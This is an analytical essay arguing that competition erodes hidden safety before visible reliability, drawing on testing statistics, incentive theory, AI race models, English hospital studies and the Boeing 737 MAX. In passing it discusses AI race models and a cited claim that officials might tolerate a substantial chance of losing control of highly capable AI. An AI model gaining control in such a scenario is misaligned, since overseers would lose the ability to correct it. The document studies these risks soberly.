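# Why competitive pressure erodes hidden safety in military systems before visible reliability

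## The claim and the reasoning behind it

Armed forces buy weapons, and now artificial intelligence (AI), in competition with other armed forces, and the firms that build these systems compete for the orders. A recurring claim in writing on military technology is that developers and armed forces under pressure from a rival first cut the safety properties that tests and ordinary use do not reveal, while they keep up the performance that everybody can see. For example, they make sure that a missile still hits its target on the range, but they give less and less attention to whether it is safe in a warehouse fire, whether a thief could launch it and whether its software can handle a situation that nobody rehearsed, and this neglect may go unnoticed for years.

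Competitive pressure here means the loss that a developer, military service or state expects if it is slower or weaker than a rival firm or an enemy. Visible reliability is how often a system does its job in testing and normal use. A hidden safety property is one whose absence shows only in rare, new or hostile conditions.

The claim is that competitive pressure erodes hidden safety before visible reliability, which is narrower than the familiar complaint that haste is bad for safety. A programme so rushed that its weapon fails half its trials is not an example, because its visible reliability has eroded too. The claim also doesn't assume that anyone is cynical. If tests miss certain faults and rewards depend on test results, a conscientious manager with a deadline will also come to neglect those faults, only more slowly than a careless one.

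### What a buyer can see, and when

A buyer can measure some properties of a military system, such as range, speed, accuracy and payload, in an afternoon trial and write the numbers into a contract.

Other qualities show only in use, such as how often the engine needs new parts, how badly the display tires a crew on a night watch, and how well the software works after the fifth update. Buyers eventually learn about these qualities because every week of service adds evidence, so a supplier that wants the next order has a reason to care about them.

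Other properties show only in rare or hostile events, such as a fire, a crash, jamming, capture by the enemy, or a combination of inputs that no designer imagined. A system can spend decades in peacetime service without such an event. Hidden safety belongs to this last group, but the group's boundary is not fixed. A munition's behaviour in a fire, for example, is hidden until somebody pays to burn a few munitions. Much of the work of assurance (establishing justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system has a stated property) consists of spending money to move a property from this group into one of the others.

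*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June 2026, directs US national security agencies to assure four properties in the AI they adopt, and defines each one. Reliability is "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Robustness is the ability "to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including circumstances "outside intended operating conditions". Steerability is the ability "to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it will "pursue a given set of objectives". Controllability is the ability "to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to "take corrective action as needed".

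The definition of reliability includes the words "under given conditions", so a system can be perfectly reliable and still be dangerous one step outside the conditions in the test plan. This makes reliability the closest of the four properties to what a trial measures. Trials can partly check the others. A tester can check robustness to rain by waiting for rain, and can check controllability by pressing the stop button in a demonstration. But the demonstration doesn't show whether the stop command gets through when the enemy is jamming the radio link and the operator has four seconds to decide. Steerability is harder still to test because its definition refers to internal behaviour, and two systems can give identical answers in every test for different internal reasons, then behave differently only when conditions change.

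Resistance to misuse belongs on the list as a fifth property. It means how hard it is for an enemy, thief or unauthorised user to exploit, copy or take over a system. The White House does not define it, but its definition of "AI security", which covers the protection of "confidentiality, integrity, and availability", partly overlaps with it. Resistance to misuse is probably the clearest example of a hidden property, because nobody tries to misuse the system in a friendly trial.

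### Why trials miss rare faults

The limits of testing are partly arithmetic. If a system has a fixed probability p of failing on each use, the chance that it passes all n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. If it does pass them all, the largest p still compatible with that record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of (1 − p) is about −p, so this p is roughly 3/n.

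Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that nobody observed in a drug trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to the analysis of drug safety evidence, presents it as a regulatory expectation, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns reviewers that detecting no adverse events does not show that a treatment is harmless. Likewise, a tester who sees no failures in 300 weapon trials can state with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1%.

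A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses has a 97% chance (0.9999^300) of not appearing in 300 trials. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about 30,000 trials, and few buyers of an expensive missile will fire even 300. If the service then fields 1,000 launchers and crews use each one 100 times, it should expect about ten failures, even if none occurred in testing.

For systems that must almost never fail, measuring reliability by testing takes impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of the kind used in aviation, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails about once every ten billion hours on average. A tester running one copy should expect to wait 1.1 million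 years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait is still 114 years, and one failure is far too few for a sound estimate.

Testing can take impractically long even when engineers fix each bug they find and the program improves. Butler and Finelli worked through this case with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.1 after the second fix and to below 0.001 after the sixth. Extending the trend, they calculated that the program would meet a one-in-a-billion standard only after 23 fixes, and that finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running, because the remaining bugs rarely cause failures. The wait is much shorter for systems that act seldom and that testers can run quickly. If a program handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, it falls to 1.3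 years. This does not help with a flight control computer, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

All of this assumes that the trials resemble actual use. That assumption fails in the case that matters most for weapons, when an enemy looks for a situation that breaks the system and then repeats it. The 3/n bound applies to failures in randomly drawn situations, so it does not limit how often such an enemy can make the system fail.

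Even without an enemy, a test can miss failures that appear only at scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically evaluate a language model (an AI system that produces text) on hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas people send deployed models billions of queries a day. As a partial remedy, they estimate the probability that each test query would produce a dangerous answer, which is often small but above zero, instead of only recording whether it did. They then extrapolate from the riskiest test queries to the riskiest ones that a much larger deployment would contain. When they forecast misuse risk at 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. This makes the arithmetic above less bleak for systems that testers can easily query many times. But a factor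 of ten is a wide margin, the method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, and the misuse experiments simulated attackers who do not adapt to what they see.

So confidence about rare events has to come mostly from analyzing the design, building in redundancy, deliberately trying to break the system, and recording why each decision seemed safe. That work is slow, takes skilled people's time, and produces nothing to demonstrate on a test range.

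### Why effort follows measurement

Economists have a theory of what people do when an employer can measure only part of their job. Its classic statement, Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), models a principal (an employer or buyer) who wants an agent (a worker or contractor) to do several things. In its running example, a school pays teachers by pupils' test scores, and the teachers may put more work into the basic skills that the tests cover and less into encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. Likewise, a factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of worse quality, or its workers may misuse the machines.

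The model makes precise when this happens. The agent chooses how much effort to give each task, and bears a cost that depends on all the efforts together. The principal sees a noisy measure of the first task and nothing of the second, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus at rate a on the measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus rate:

a = (B1 − B2 × C12/C22) / (1 + ρσ² × (C11 − C12²/C22))

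B1 and B2 are how much the principal gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C11 and C22 are how fast each task becomes more burdensome as the agent does more of it. The denominator reflects risk through σ², the noise in the measure, and ρ, the agent's dislike of uncertain pay. More of either makes the best bonus weaker. C12 is how much extra work on one task raises the burden of the other. When the tasks compete for the same hours, C12 is positive, which lowers the best bonus on the measured task. That bonus can even be negative if the unmeasured task is valuable enough.

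Their starkest result concerns a contractor who renovates a house. The owner can measure some of what they want, such as timely completion, but not the rest, such as care and good advice, and the job is worthless if the contractor puts no effort into the unmeasurable part. If all effort draws on the same pool of attention, any bonus for timeliness makes the contractor put all their hours into it, including the hours they would have worked without a bonus, and none into care. The best contract therefore pays a flat wage, even to a contractor who is indifferent to risk.

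That last result depends on the strong assumptions that the contractor enjoys a certain amount of work for its own sake and, on a flat wage, divides it as the owner asks, and that hours on the two tasks are perfect substitutes. If either assumption is relaxed, effort shifts only partly away from the unmeasured task. The sign of C12 can also flip if the two tasks help each other, in which case rewarding the measured task increases effort on the unmeasured one too. This is a weak spot in the argument about weapons, because tidy code and good welding improve both ordinary reliability and rare-event safety. Where that holds, pressure for visible results should also protect hidden safety. The claim should hold best for hidden work that contributes nothing to the demonstration, such as locks against unauthorised use or defences against hackers.

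*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel prize lecture (2016), explicitly applies the theory to safety, using the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico as one example. The company's exploration arm was encouraged to explore more aggressively, and successful exploration is easy to count. It is much harder to monitor whether staff follow every safety rule, and a slightly late repair to a backup system looks like a trivial risk at the time. Holmström offers this as one likely culprit among several, and the example works better as an illustration of the theory than as proof.

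Holmström describes two ways to protect a task that is hard to measure. The principal can pay for it directly, however poor the measure, or weaken the reward for the competing task so that neglecting the first becomes less tempting. For example, a school board can drop bonuses for test scores. Holmström and Milgrom cite the economists Laffont and Tirole, who used concern for quality to explain why governments often reimburse a contractor's costs instead of fixing a price. Holmström and Milgrom also found that a principal should sort tasks by how measurable they are and give them to different people, which is roughly the argument for a separate safety office.

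Competition makes the second course hard to take. A government can weaken the incentives in its own contracts, but not those an enemy creates. If the reward for being first comes from a war that the slower side may lose, or from a market in which the slower firm gets no order, nobody can turn it down.

### Two developers and ten months

A small model shows how rivalry feeds the shift. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

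Two identical developers each have ten months before a buyer chooses between them. The first spends m months on measured performance and the remaining 10 − m on hidden safety. If the second spends n months on measured performance, the first wins with probability m^r/(m^r + n^r). The exponent r is the intensity of competition. At r = 1 the chance of winning is proportional to the months spent, and as r rises, a small lead matters more. The winner gets a prize V = 100. Each month taken from hidden safety lowers the developer's payoff by c = 5, which stands for the accidents, lawsuits and guilt that it expects to bear itself later.

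The developer picks m to maximise 100 × m^r/(m^r + n^r) − 5m. At the best choice, the last month moved into measured performance brings in exactly what it costs:

V × r × m^(r−1) × n^r / (m^r + n^r)² = c

Because the two developers are identical, they choose the same m. Setting n = m simplifies the left side to rV/4m, so m = rV/4c, which is 5r with the values used here. At r = 1, each developer spends five months on measured performance and five on hidden safety. At r = 1.6, each spends eight months on measured performance and two on hidden safety.

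Suppose two developers each spend five months on visible reliability, and one considers a sixth. At r = 1, the extra month raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 54.5%, a gain worth 4.5 against a cost of 5, so it stays at five. At r = 1.6, the same month raises the chance to about 57.2%, a gain worth 7.2, so it adds the month. Its rival reasons the same way, and both stop at eight months, where each still wins exactly half the time. Compared with both staying at five, each developer has taken three months from hidden safety without improving its odds.

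If the buyer can see a fifth of the hidden work, for example through an audit or an independent attack on the system, the developer's score becomes m + 0.2 × (10 − m). Moving a month from hidden safety to visible work now adds only 0.8 to the score, and each extra point matters a little less because both developers already have points from their hidden months. At r = 1.6 the equilibrium falls to m = 5.5, and hidden safety rises from 2 months to 4.5. Seeing a fifth of the hidden work therefore restores most of the hidden safety lost to competition.

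| Setting | Months on measured performance | Months on hidden safety |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1, hidden work invisible | 5 | 5 |
| r = 1.6, hidden work invisible | 8 | 2 |
| r = 2, hidden work invisible | 10 | 0 |
| r = 1.6, buyer sees a fifth of hidden work | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| r = 1.6, cost c doubled to 10 | 4 | 6 |
| r = 1.6, prize V halved to 50 | 4 | 6 |

The assumption that buyers reward m and cannot see the rest more or less guarantees that harder competition raises m. The model adds a sense of which factors could change the outcome and how much a little visibility could help. The assumption that the ten months are fixed matters more than it looks, because rivalry can also bring bigger budgets and more engineers. If total effort grows fast enough, hidden safety can grow even as its share of that effort shrinks. The model fits best where time is the main constraint, as when the deadline is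 an enemy's next offensive or a rival's launch date. Also, c includes only harm to the developer, not to the crew inside the vehicle.

### Models of a race, and an experiment

Published race models mostly don't distinguish visible reliability from hidden safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises the best known, by Armstrong and colleagues (2016). In that model, several teams race towards a transformative AI. Each has a level of capability, which sets how fast it could go with no precautions, and picks a level of safety, which sets its chance of avoiding disaster. The team with the highest score wins. Every team can improve its chances of winning by cutting safety, which pushes the others to cut theirs. The payoffs also depend on the teams' enmity, meaning how much each minds a rival's victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a game between two countries,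 with a win probability closer to the one above. Technological uncertainty in that game corresponds to low intensity here, and as it shrinks, the smallest lead in capability brings certain victory. The paper also argues that self-interest could still lead countries to a moratorium.

In these models, safety is a single quantity that racers cut because it slows them down. That gives a reason to expect less safety under competition, but expecting the invisible part to go first also requires the multitask argument. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms run a common risk of disaster. A low risk sustains perpetual racing, which a high risk rules out, and hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. If that is right, both sides would keep racing if their tests led them to underestimate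 a danger that would have stopped them had they known of it.

However, not all economic theory predicts that competition erodes safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Safety accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, cost the firm that deployed the model through fines or lost reputation. A safer product therefore lowers a firm's costs, which helps it win sales from rivals. In equilibrium, competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's joint profit. The provider may invest too little because it does not collect the full value of its safety work.

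This contradicts the slogan that competition erodes safety. It is less clear whether it contradicts the claim about hidden safety, because Tsoy deliberately restricts the model to lower-impact errors that follow regular statistical patterns and sets catastrophic risks aside. Frequent small accidents are the kind that show up in ordinary use, so in the terms of the ten-month example, c is large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source. Together, the two suggest that competition can lead firms to improve safety where accidents cost them money and neglect it elsewhere. That is close to what the claim predicts, but both arguments are theoretical.

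Direct evidence on behaviour is thin. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people compete in a simple race. Players repeatedly chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but added to their private risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%, and analysed 338 participants.

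The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 60% as at 90%, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. In an analysis the researchers label exploratory, players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent had just done so and when they were behind in the race. The effect of being behind was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113).

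The finding fits the idea that fear of a rival drives risk-taking more than calculation of the risk does. But every pair competed under the same rules, so the experiment has no comparison group without a race. Participants could also read the risk of Unsafe development in the instructions, so the experiment does not test hidden risk.

### Is there a race at all?

Some of the most careful writing on military AI accepts the danger but disputes that there is an arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applied a standard definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace. It defines an arms race as abnormal growth in rival states' military spending, above 10% a year against a historical norm of 4 to 5%. AI did not come close to meeting this definition. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending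 on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020 at $5 billion, about 0.7% of its budget. AI is also a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. Scharre preferred the term security dilemma, which describes a situation where one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind.

Fear of a race can still do harm. Scharre argued that militaries trying to field AI before their competitors may accept more risk than they otherwise would, cut testing short and deploy accident-prone systems. Rivals then see the rush and hurry too. He expected this "race to the bottom" on safety to become especially acute in wartime. Among other remedies, he recommended that states avoid talk of an AI arms race, since it may encourage others to take the same shortcuts.

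His main precedent is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 American servicemembers. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, a condition in which a descending rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19. The skipped tests fit the claim well because they concerned an unusual flight condition, but the pressure came from a budget office rather than a foreign rival. The programme manager said that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than complete testing. The Osprey therefore shows that schedule pressure can lead a programme to skip tests for rare conditions, but it is weaker evidence that competition between states has the same effect.

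Scharre also acknowledges forces that work in favor of safety. Soldiers want weapons that they can trust and forces that their commanders can control. Military specifications often demand more robustness than commercial ones, even if that makes equipment larger, heavier or less convenient. The US Navy's submarine service keeps its accident rate extremely low through strict procedure. But armed forces tolerate accidents in a way that civilian firms do not. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents outside combat killed more than 5,000 American servicemembers, nearly 32% of all military deaths. Slow bureaucracy does not ensure safety either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. The safety being given up may also be hidden from the officials who cut it, as well as from the buyer. Scharre suggests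 that institutions under pressure can distort their own perception of a risk, as sociologists have argued about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

Five years later, Arbel and Tokson (2026), both law professors, took the sceptical case further in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They dispute the US government's description of itself as racing China, arguing that competition in AI has no finish line. Knowledge also spreads to competitors. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. The release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model of the same type out four months later. A leader who speeds up may therefore just speed up the others too. They concede exceptions, such as stealth aircraft, where a lead has lasted for decades because it rests on factories and craft knowledge. These exceptions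 matter here because many weapons are more like stealth aircraft than chatbots in this respect.

Yet Arbel and Tokson say their greatest worry about the race idea is its effect on safety. They think that without it, ordinary commercial competition would leave developers time to test, if only to avoid liability. In their view, belief in a race gives developers real pressure or a convenient excuse to rush, and their rushing then seems to confirm that there is a race.

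Others accept the premise of a race and reach a similar conclusion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that building highly capable AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so those willing to neglect safety may build it first. It also suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of such a system if the alternative looked like defeat.

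Most of the disagreement is about the size of the prize, V. In the ten-month example, halving V from 100 to 50 at r = 1.6 raises hidden safety from two months to six. If the critics are right that a lead in AI is brief and worth little, governments and firms have less reason to cut hidden safety. They will act on that only if they believe it, because their choices depend on the V that officials and executives perceive. The claim about hidden safety therefore requires that they expect to lose by being slower, and it matters little whether a race exists by Wallace's spending test. The speeches that Arbel and Tokson collect, including Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's remark that in military AI "speed wins", are decent evidence of that expectation in Washington.

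### What would count against the claim

One finding that would count against this argument is that visible reliability falls along with hidden safety when pressure rises. If hurried programmes produce weapons that also miss more targets and break down more often, then pressure makes work worse in general, and the explanation based on measurement is unnecessary. Checking this requires figures for performance in trials or ordinary service before and after the pressure began, which many accounts of disasters leave out because their writers are mainly interested in the disaster.

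The claim allows for developers protecting some hidden safety under heavy pressure where a law, an inspector or a strong professional culture requires it. But if they commonly did so without any of these, that would also count against the claim, because the incentives in the models would be too weak to matter. Such cases would most likely come from soldiers' own interest in weapons that do not kill them.

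The most serious objection to the claim is that hidden defects may be just as common in programmes without competitive pressure. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 trials has a 97% chance of not appearing in 300 tests, whatever the schedule. Designers also misjudge risks, budgets run out, and some safety features are reasonably given up to save weight or gain range. When a weapon developed in a rush fails in a rare event, the failure is therefore consistent with the claim, but also with designers simply not knowing about the flaw. Telling these explanations apart requires either a comparable system built without the pressure or documents showing that people knew of the safety work and dropped it to save time. Such documents are easiest to find after an accident, when investigators can compel their release, so the known cases are skewed towards weapons that went wrong. Rushed weapons that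 turned out to have no hidden defects, and unhurried ones with a flaw that no event has yet exposed, leave far fewer records.

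## English hospitals: competition, waiting times and death rates

A fair test of the claim compares similar organisations under strong and weak competitive pressure, which are easier to find among hospitals than among weapons programmes. England's National Health Service (NHS), which treats patients free of charge, has made its hospitals compete twice, from 1991 and from 2006. Both times, some hospitals had many rivals nearby and others had almost none, so economists could compare them.

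### Shorter waits and more deaths in the 1990s

*Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?* (Bevan and Skellern, 2011) describes the "internal market" that the government set up in 1991. Health authorities became buyers of care and chose which hospitals to contract with. Some general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors who refer patients to hospital, also received cash budgets to buy care. Hospitals were under competitive pressure because they lost income when a neighbour took their contracts. Buyers could see prices and waiting times, but nobody published hospitals' death rates, so buyers had little idea which hospitals were better at keeping patients alive.

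Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and quality*, measured this hidden quality by the death rate after heart attacks. Regulators collect that figure routinely, and some researchers treat it as a marker of a hospital's overall quality (Mordoh 2011, *Critical Review of Quality and Competition Measures*). It also suits a test of hidden quality because ambulances usually take heart attack patients to the closest hospital, so a hospital wins few extra patients by treating them well (Colla, Bynum and colleagues 2018, *Hospital Competition, Quality, and Expenditures in the US Medicare Population*).

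Hospitals with many rivals are mostly in cities, where patients may be poorer or sicker, so the effect of competition is hard to distinguish from the effect of location. The timing of government policy helps separate the two. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003), in the working paper version of *Competition and Quality*, followed hospitals from 1991 to 1999 and counted, in three ways, the rivals within 30 minutes' drive of each. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then discouraged it. City hospitals may always have had higher death rates, but a constant difference cannot explain a gap that changes with the policy.

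Hospitals facing more competition had higher death rates after heart attacks, and the gap was widest around 1995, when competition was at its height. New technology was lowering death rates everywhere, but over the whole period the extra deaths associated with competition more than offset those gains. Competition also shortened waiting times. Propper and colleagues conclude that hospitals in competitive areas let unmeasured quality fall in order to improve the waiting times that buyers could see.

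This is close to what the claim predicts, because visible performance improved while hidden quality got worse. If competition had simply left hospitals short of money or made them careless, waits should have lengthened too. However, the researchers inferred the trade-off from waiting times and death rates, and did not observe managers moving nurses or beds from emergency care to planned surgery.

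There are other reasons for caution. The earlier *Does Competition Between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2004) also linked competition to more deaths, but the effect was small. It used a single average death rate per hospital for 1995 to 1998, which makes the effect of competition hard to separate from the effects of being in a city. Most experts think the internal market never gave hospitals strong financial reasons to change their behaviour, which makes a large effect on deaths a little surprising. Propper and colleagues also acknowledge that hospitals might have improved the services for which patients and buyers could go elsewhere, so competition could have raised overall quality even as heart attack care got worse.

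Heart attacks are common, so the quality of heart attack care was hidden only because nobody published the death rates. The 1990s evidence therefore bears on whether organisations neglect what their buyers don't measure. It is less informative about faults that appear only in rare events.

### Fixed prices and fewer deaths after 2006

In January 2006, every patient in England gained the right to choose a hospital for planned treatment. The government paid hospitals a fixed national price for each procedure, so hospitals could not compete on price. It also set up a website where patients could compare hospitals' waiting times, infection rates and death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were.

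Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, studied 433,325 heart attack patients treated between 2002 and 2008. For each GP practice they drew a circle wide enough to take in 95% of its patients' journeys for a given planned operation, such as a hip replacement. They then worked out each hospital's share s of the operations in that circle and calculated

competition = −ln(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

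The index is 0 for a single hospital. When hospitals have equal shares, it is the natural logarithm of the number of hospitals, or 0.69 for two and 1.39 for four. Cooper and colleagues tested whether death rates fell faster after mid-2006 where the index was higher, adjusting for patients' age, sex, other illnesses and neighbourhood income, and for fixed differences between hospitals and between GP practices.

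Heart attack death rates fell faster where hospitals faced more competition. For each extra point on the competition index, the death rate fell 0.14 percentage points a quarter faster. Going from two equal hospitals to four adds 0.69 to the index, so the death rate would fall about 0.39 percentage points a year faster (0.69 × 0.14 × 4). For comparison, the national rate fell from 15.6% in 2002 to 12.0% in 2008. Cooper and colleagues estimated that this meant roughly 300 fewer heart attack deaths a year.

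*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) used the same reform and a similar before-and-after comparison, and also found that competition lowered death rates after 2006. Carol Propper also co-wrote the best-known study finding that competition increased deaths in the 1990s, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to the researchers' politics. *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality* (Gaynor, Propper and Seiler) found that the reform changed which hospitals patients went to and saved lives among people having heart bypass surgery.

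### The dispute over the 2006 results

The prime minister cited Cooper's work in support of extending competition, and the argument became heated. Allyson Pollock and other critics wrote in the *Lancet* that the work showed a statistical association, not a cause. According to Medical Xpress' *UK government claims that patient choice improves health care is based on flawed research* (2011), they pointed to the effect of better prevention and treatment of heart attacks, and saw no evidence that figures on planned operations were a good measure of choice or competition.

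Better treatment would bias the result only if it reached competitive areas sooner, which is possible if city hospitals adopt new techniques first. Cooper and colleagues ran several checks for this. When they replaced hospital competition with competition between local secondary schools, which should not affect heart attacks, the effect almost disappeared. When they instead used an indicator for being in a city, the effect halved and was no longer statistically significant.

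The city check does not rule out a city effect as large as the main result, because its estimate is so imprecise. The researchers stress that death rates in competitive and uncompetitive areas followed the same trend before the reform. That holds for their preferred index, but on three of seven alternative measures death rates had been falling more slowly in competitive areas before 2006, so some of the later improvement may be those areas catching up. When the researchers estimated the effect year by year, only the 2007 estimate was statistically significant. The result is probably real, but weaker than the figure of 300 lives suggests.

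Later work is mixed. *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality* reports that the reform reduced deaths after hip fractures but had no statistically significant effect on deaths from heart attacks or strokes. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, found that public hospitals with more rivals gave worse care for hip and knee replacements after the reform, and that waits for those operations grew longer. Visible and hidden quality fell together in this case, which doesn't fit the claim that competition erodes hidden quality first. Skellern (2017), in *The hospital as a multi-product firm*, argues for judging hospitals by how much patients' own reports of their health improve after treatment. That would measure quality more fully than death rates do, especially for operations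 that almost nobody dies from.

In theory, competition at fixed prices can harm quality if the price is lower than the cost of treating one more patient, although defenders of the 2006 studies replied on the London School of Economics blog that their critics had no theory of how such harm could occur. At that price, a hospital loses money on every patient it attracts and has a reason to attract fewer. Moscelli and colleagues think the regulated prices are the likely reason for their result. Cooper and colleagues themselves cite a study of Californian hospitals in which competition raised deaths, apparently because the government paid too little for heart attack care.

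### What changed between the two reforms

| | Internal market, 1991–97 | Patient choice, from 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Negotiated | Fixed nationally |
| Who chose the hospital | Health authorities and some GPs | Patients, with their GP |
| Published figures on quality | Very few | Waiting times, infections, death rates |
| NHS funding | Slow growth | Rapid growth |
| Heart attack deaths where competition was stronger | Higher | Lower in two studies, no clear change in a third |

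Publishing death rates may have helped, but all of these conditions changed at roughly the same time, so the studies cannot separate their effects. Hospitals did not compete for heart attack patients in either period, because the ambulance usually chose the hospital, so the published figures did not directly reward a hospital for saving more of these patients.

Cooper and colleagues instead think that competition for planned surgery pushed hospitals to manage themselves better, for example by auditing their clinical work and buying new equipment, and that heart attack patients benefited along with everyone else. In the terms of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, improving planned surgery also helped improve heart attack care, and vice versa. The data give this some support, since hospitals with longer waits for hip and knee replacements also tended to have higher death rates after heart attacks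 (a correlation of 0.33). The correlation doesn't rule out a trade-off inside each hospital, because a well-run hospital could be better at both and still face a choice between them.

Price seems to me the most plausible reason for the reversal, though the data do not settle it. A hospital that has to offer a lower price must save money somewhere, and the safest choice for the hospital is to cut where the buyer has no figures. A hospital with a fixed price and a growing budget is under much less pressure to do this. If price is the reason, the claim that competition erodes hidden safety first should hold best where competition squeezes money or time, and less well where it mainly rewards being better run.

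### What the laboratory race can and cannot show

Hospital statistics record results but not the decisions behind them. Experiments can record those decisions, as Fernández Domingos and Han did in an AI race experiment reported in July 2026. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and each played a company racing against one other. In each round, if both players chose Safe development, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who had advanced further at the end won 100 units, worth £2, so winning mattered far more than the earnings from the rounds.

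The winner of a race risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from it. This risk was proportional to how often they had chosen Unsafe development, and reached its maximum if they had always chosen it. With a maximum of 90% and a typical race of nine rounds, each Unsafe choice added ten percentage points.

People chose Unsafe 56% of the time at the two higher maximums and 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%. That difference is hard to interpret because the researchers added the 10% group after seeing the earlier results, and about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups.

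When both players had just chosen Safe, falling behind had a modest effect. Each step further behind raised a player's odds of switching to Unsafe by about a third, which would take someone otherwise equally likely to choose either from 50% to 57%. An Unsafe move by the opponent had a larger effect, raising the same person's chance to about 65%. But when a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent had chosen Safe, players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers caution that these associations do not prove cause.

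The experiment cannot test which kind of safety is cut first, because it has only one kind and no buyer who inspects only part of the players' work. To test the claim, researchers could have players divide a fixed number of hours between removing faults that a buyer's inspection catches and faults that it misses. Some players would compete against a rival for the order, and others would earn a flat fee. If the claim is right, the competing players would take hours away from the faults that the inspection misses and keep up their work on the rest.

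## The Boeing 737 MAX and its flight-control software

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019. Many of the decisions behind the aircraft are documented, unlike those of the English hospitals. Investigators for the US House of Representatives collected about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that certifies American aircraft as safe, and interviewed the managers who ran the programme. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) presents their findings. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and plainly blame Boeing and the FAA, but they also include Boeing's replies.

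### Airbus's new engines and Boeing's answer

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main rival, launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet whose new engines promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing was not alarmed at first. James Albaugh, the head of its airliner business, told staff in January 2011 that he doubted Boeing would put new engines on its own short-haul jet, the 737. He thought Boeing should probably build an all-new aircraft towards the end of the decade.

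That spring, the head of American Airlines called Boeing's chief executive to say he was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade. By August, Boeing had launched the re-engined 737 that Albaugh had doubted, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft. One industry analyst estimated that re-engining the 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

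Boeing wanted the MAX to compete with the A320neo on fuel use, arrive on schedule, and let pilots of the previous model, the 737 NG, switch to it without training in a flight simulator. Simulator time is expensive for airlines, and many had no MAX simulator. In a December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, the first US customer, Boeing agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of every aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. By early 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing $200 million to nearly $400 million.

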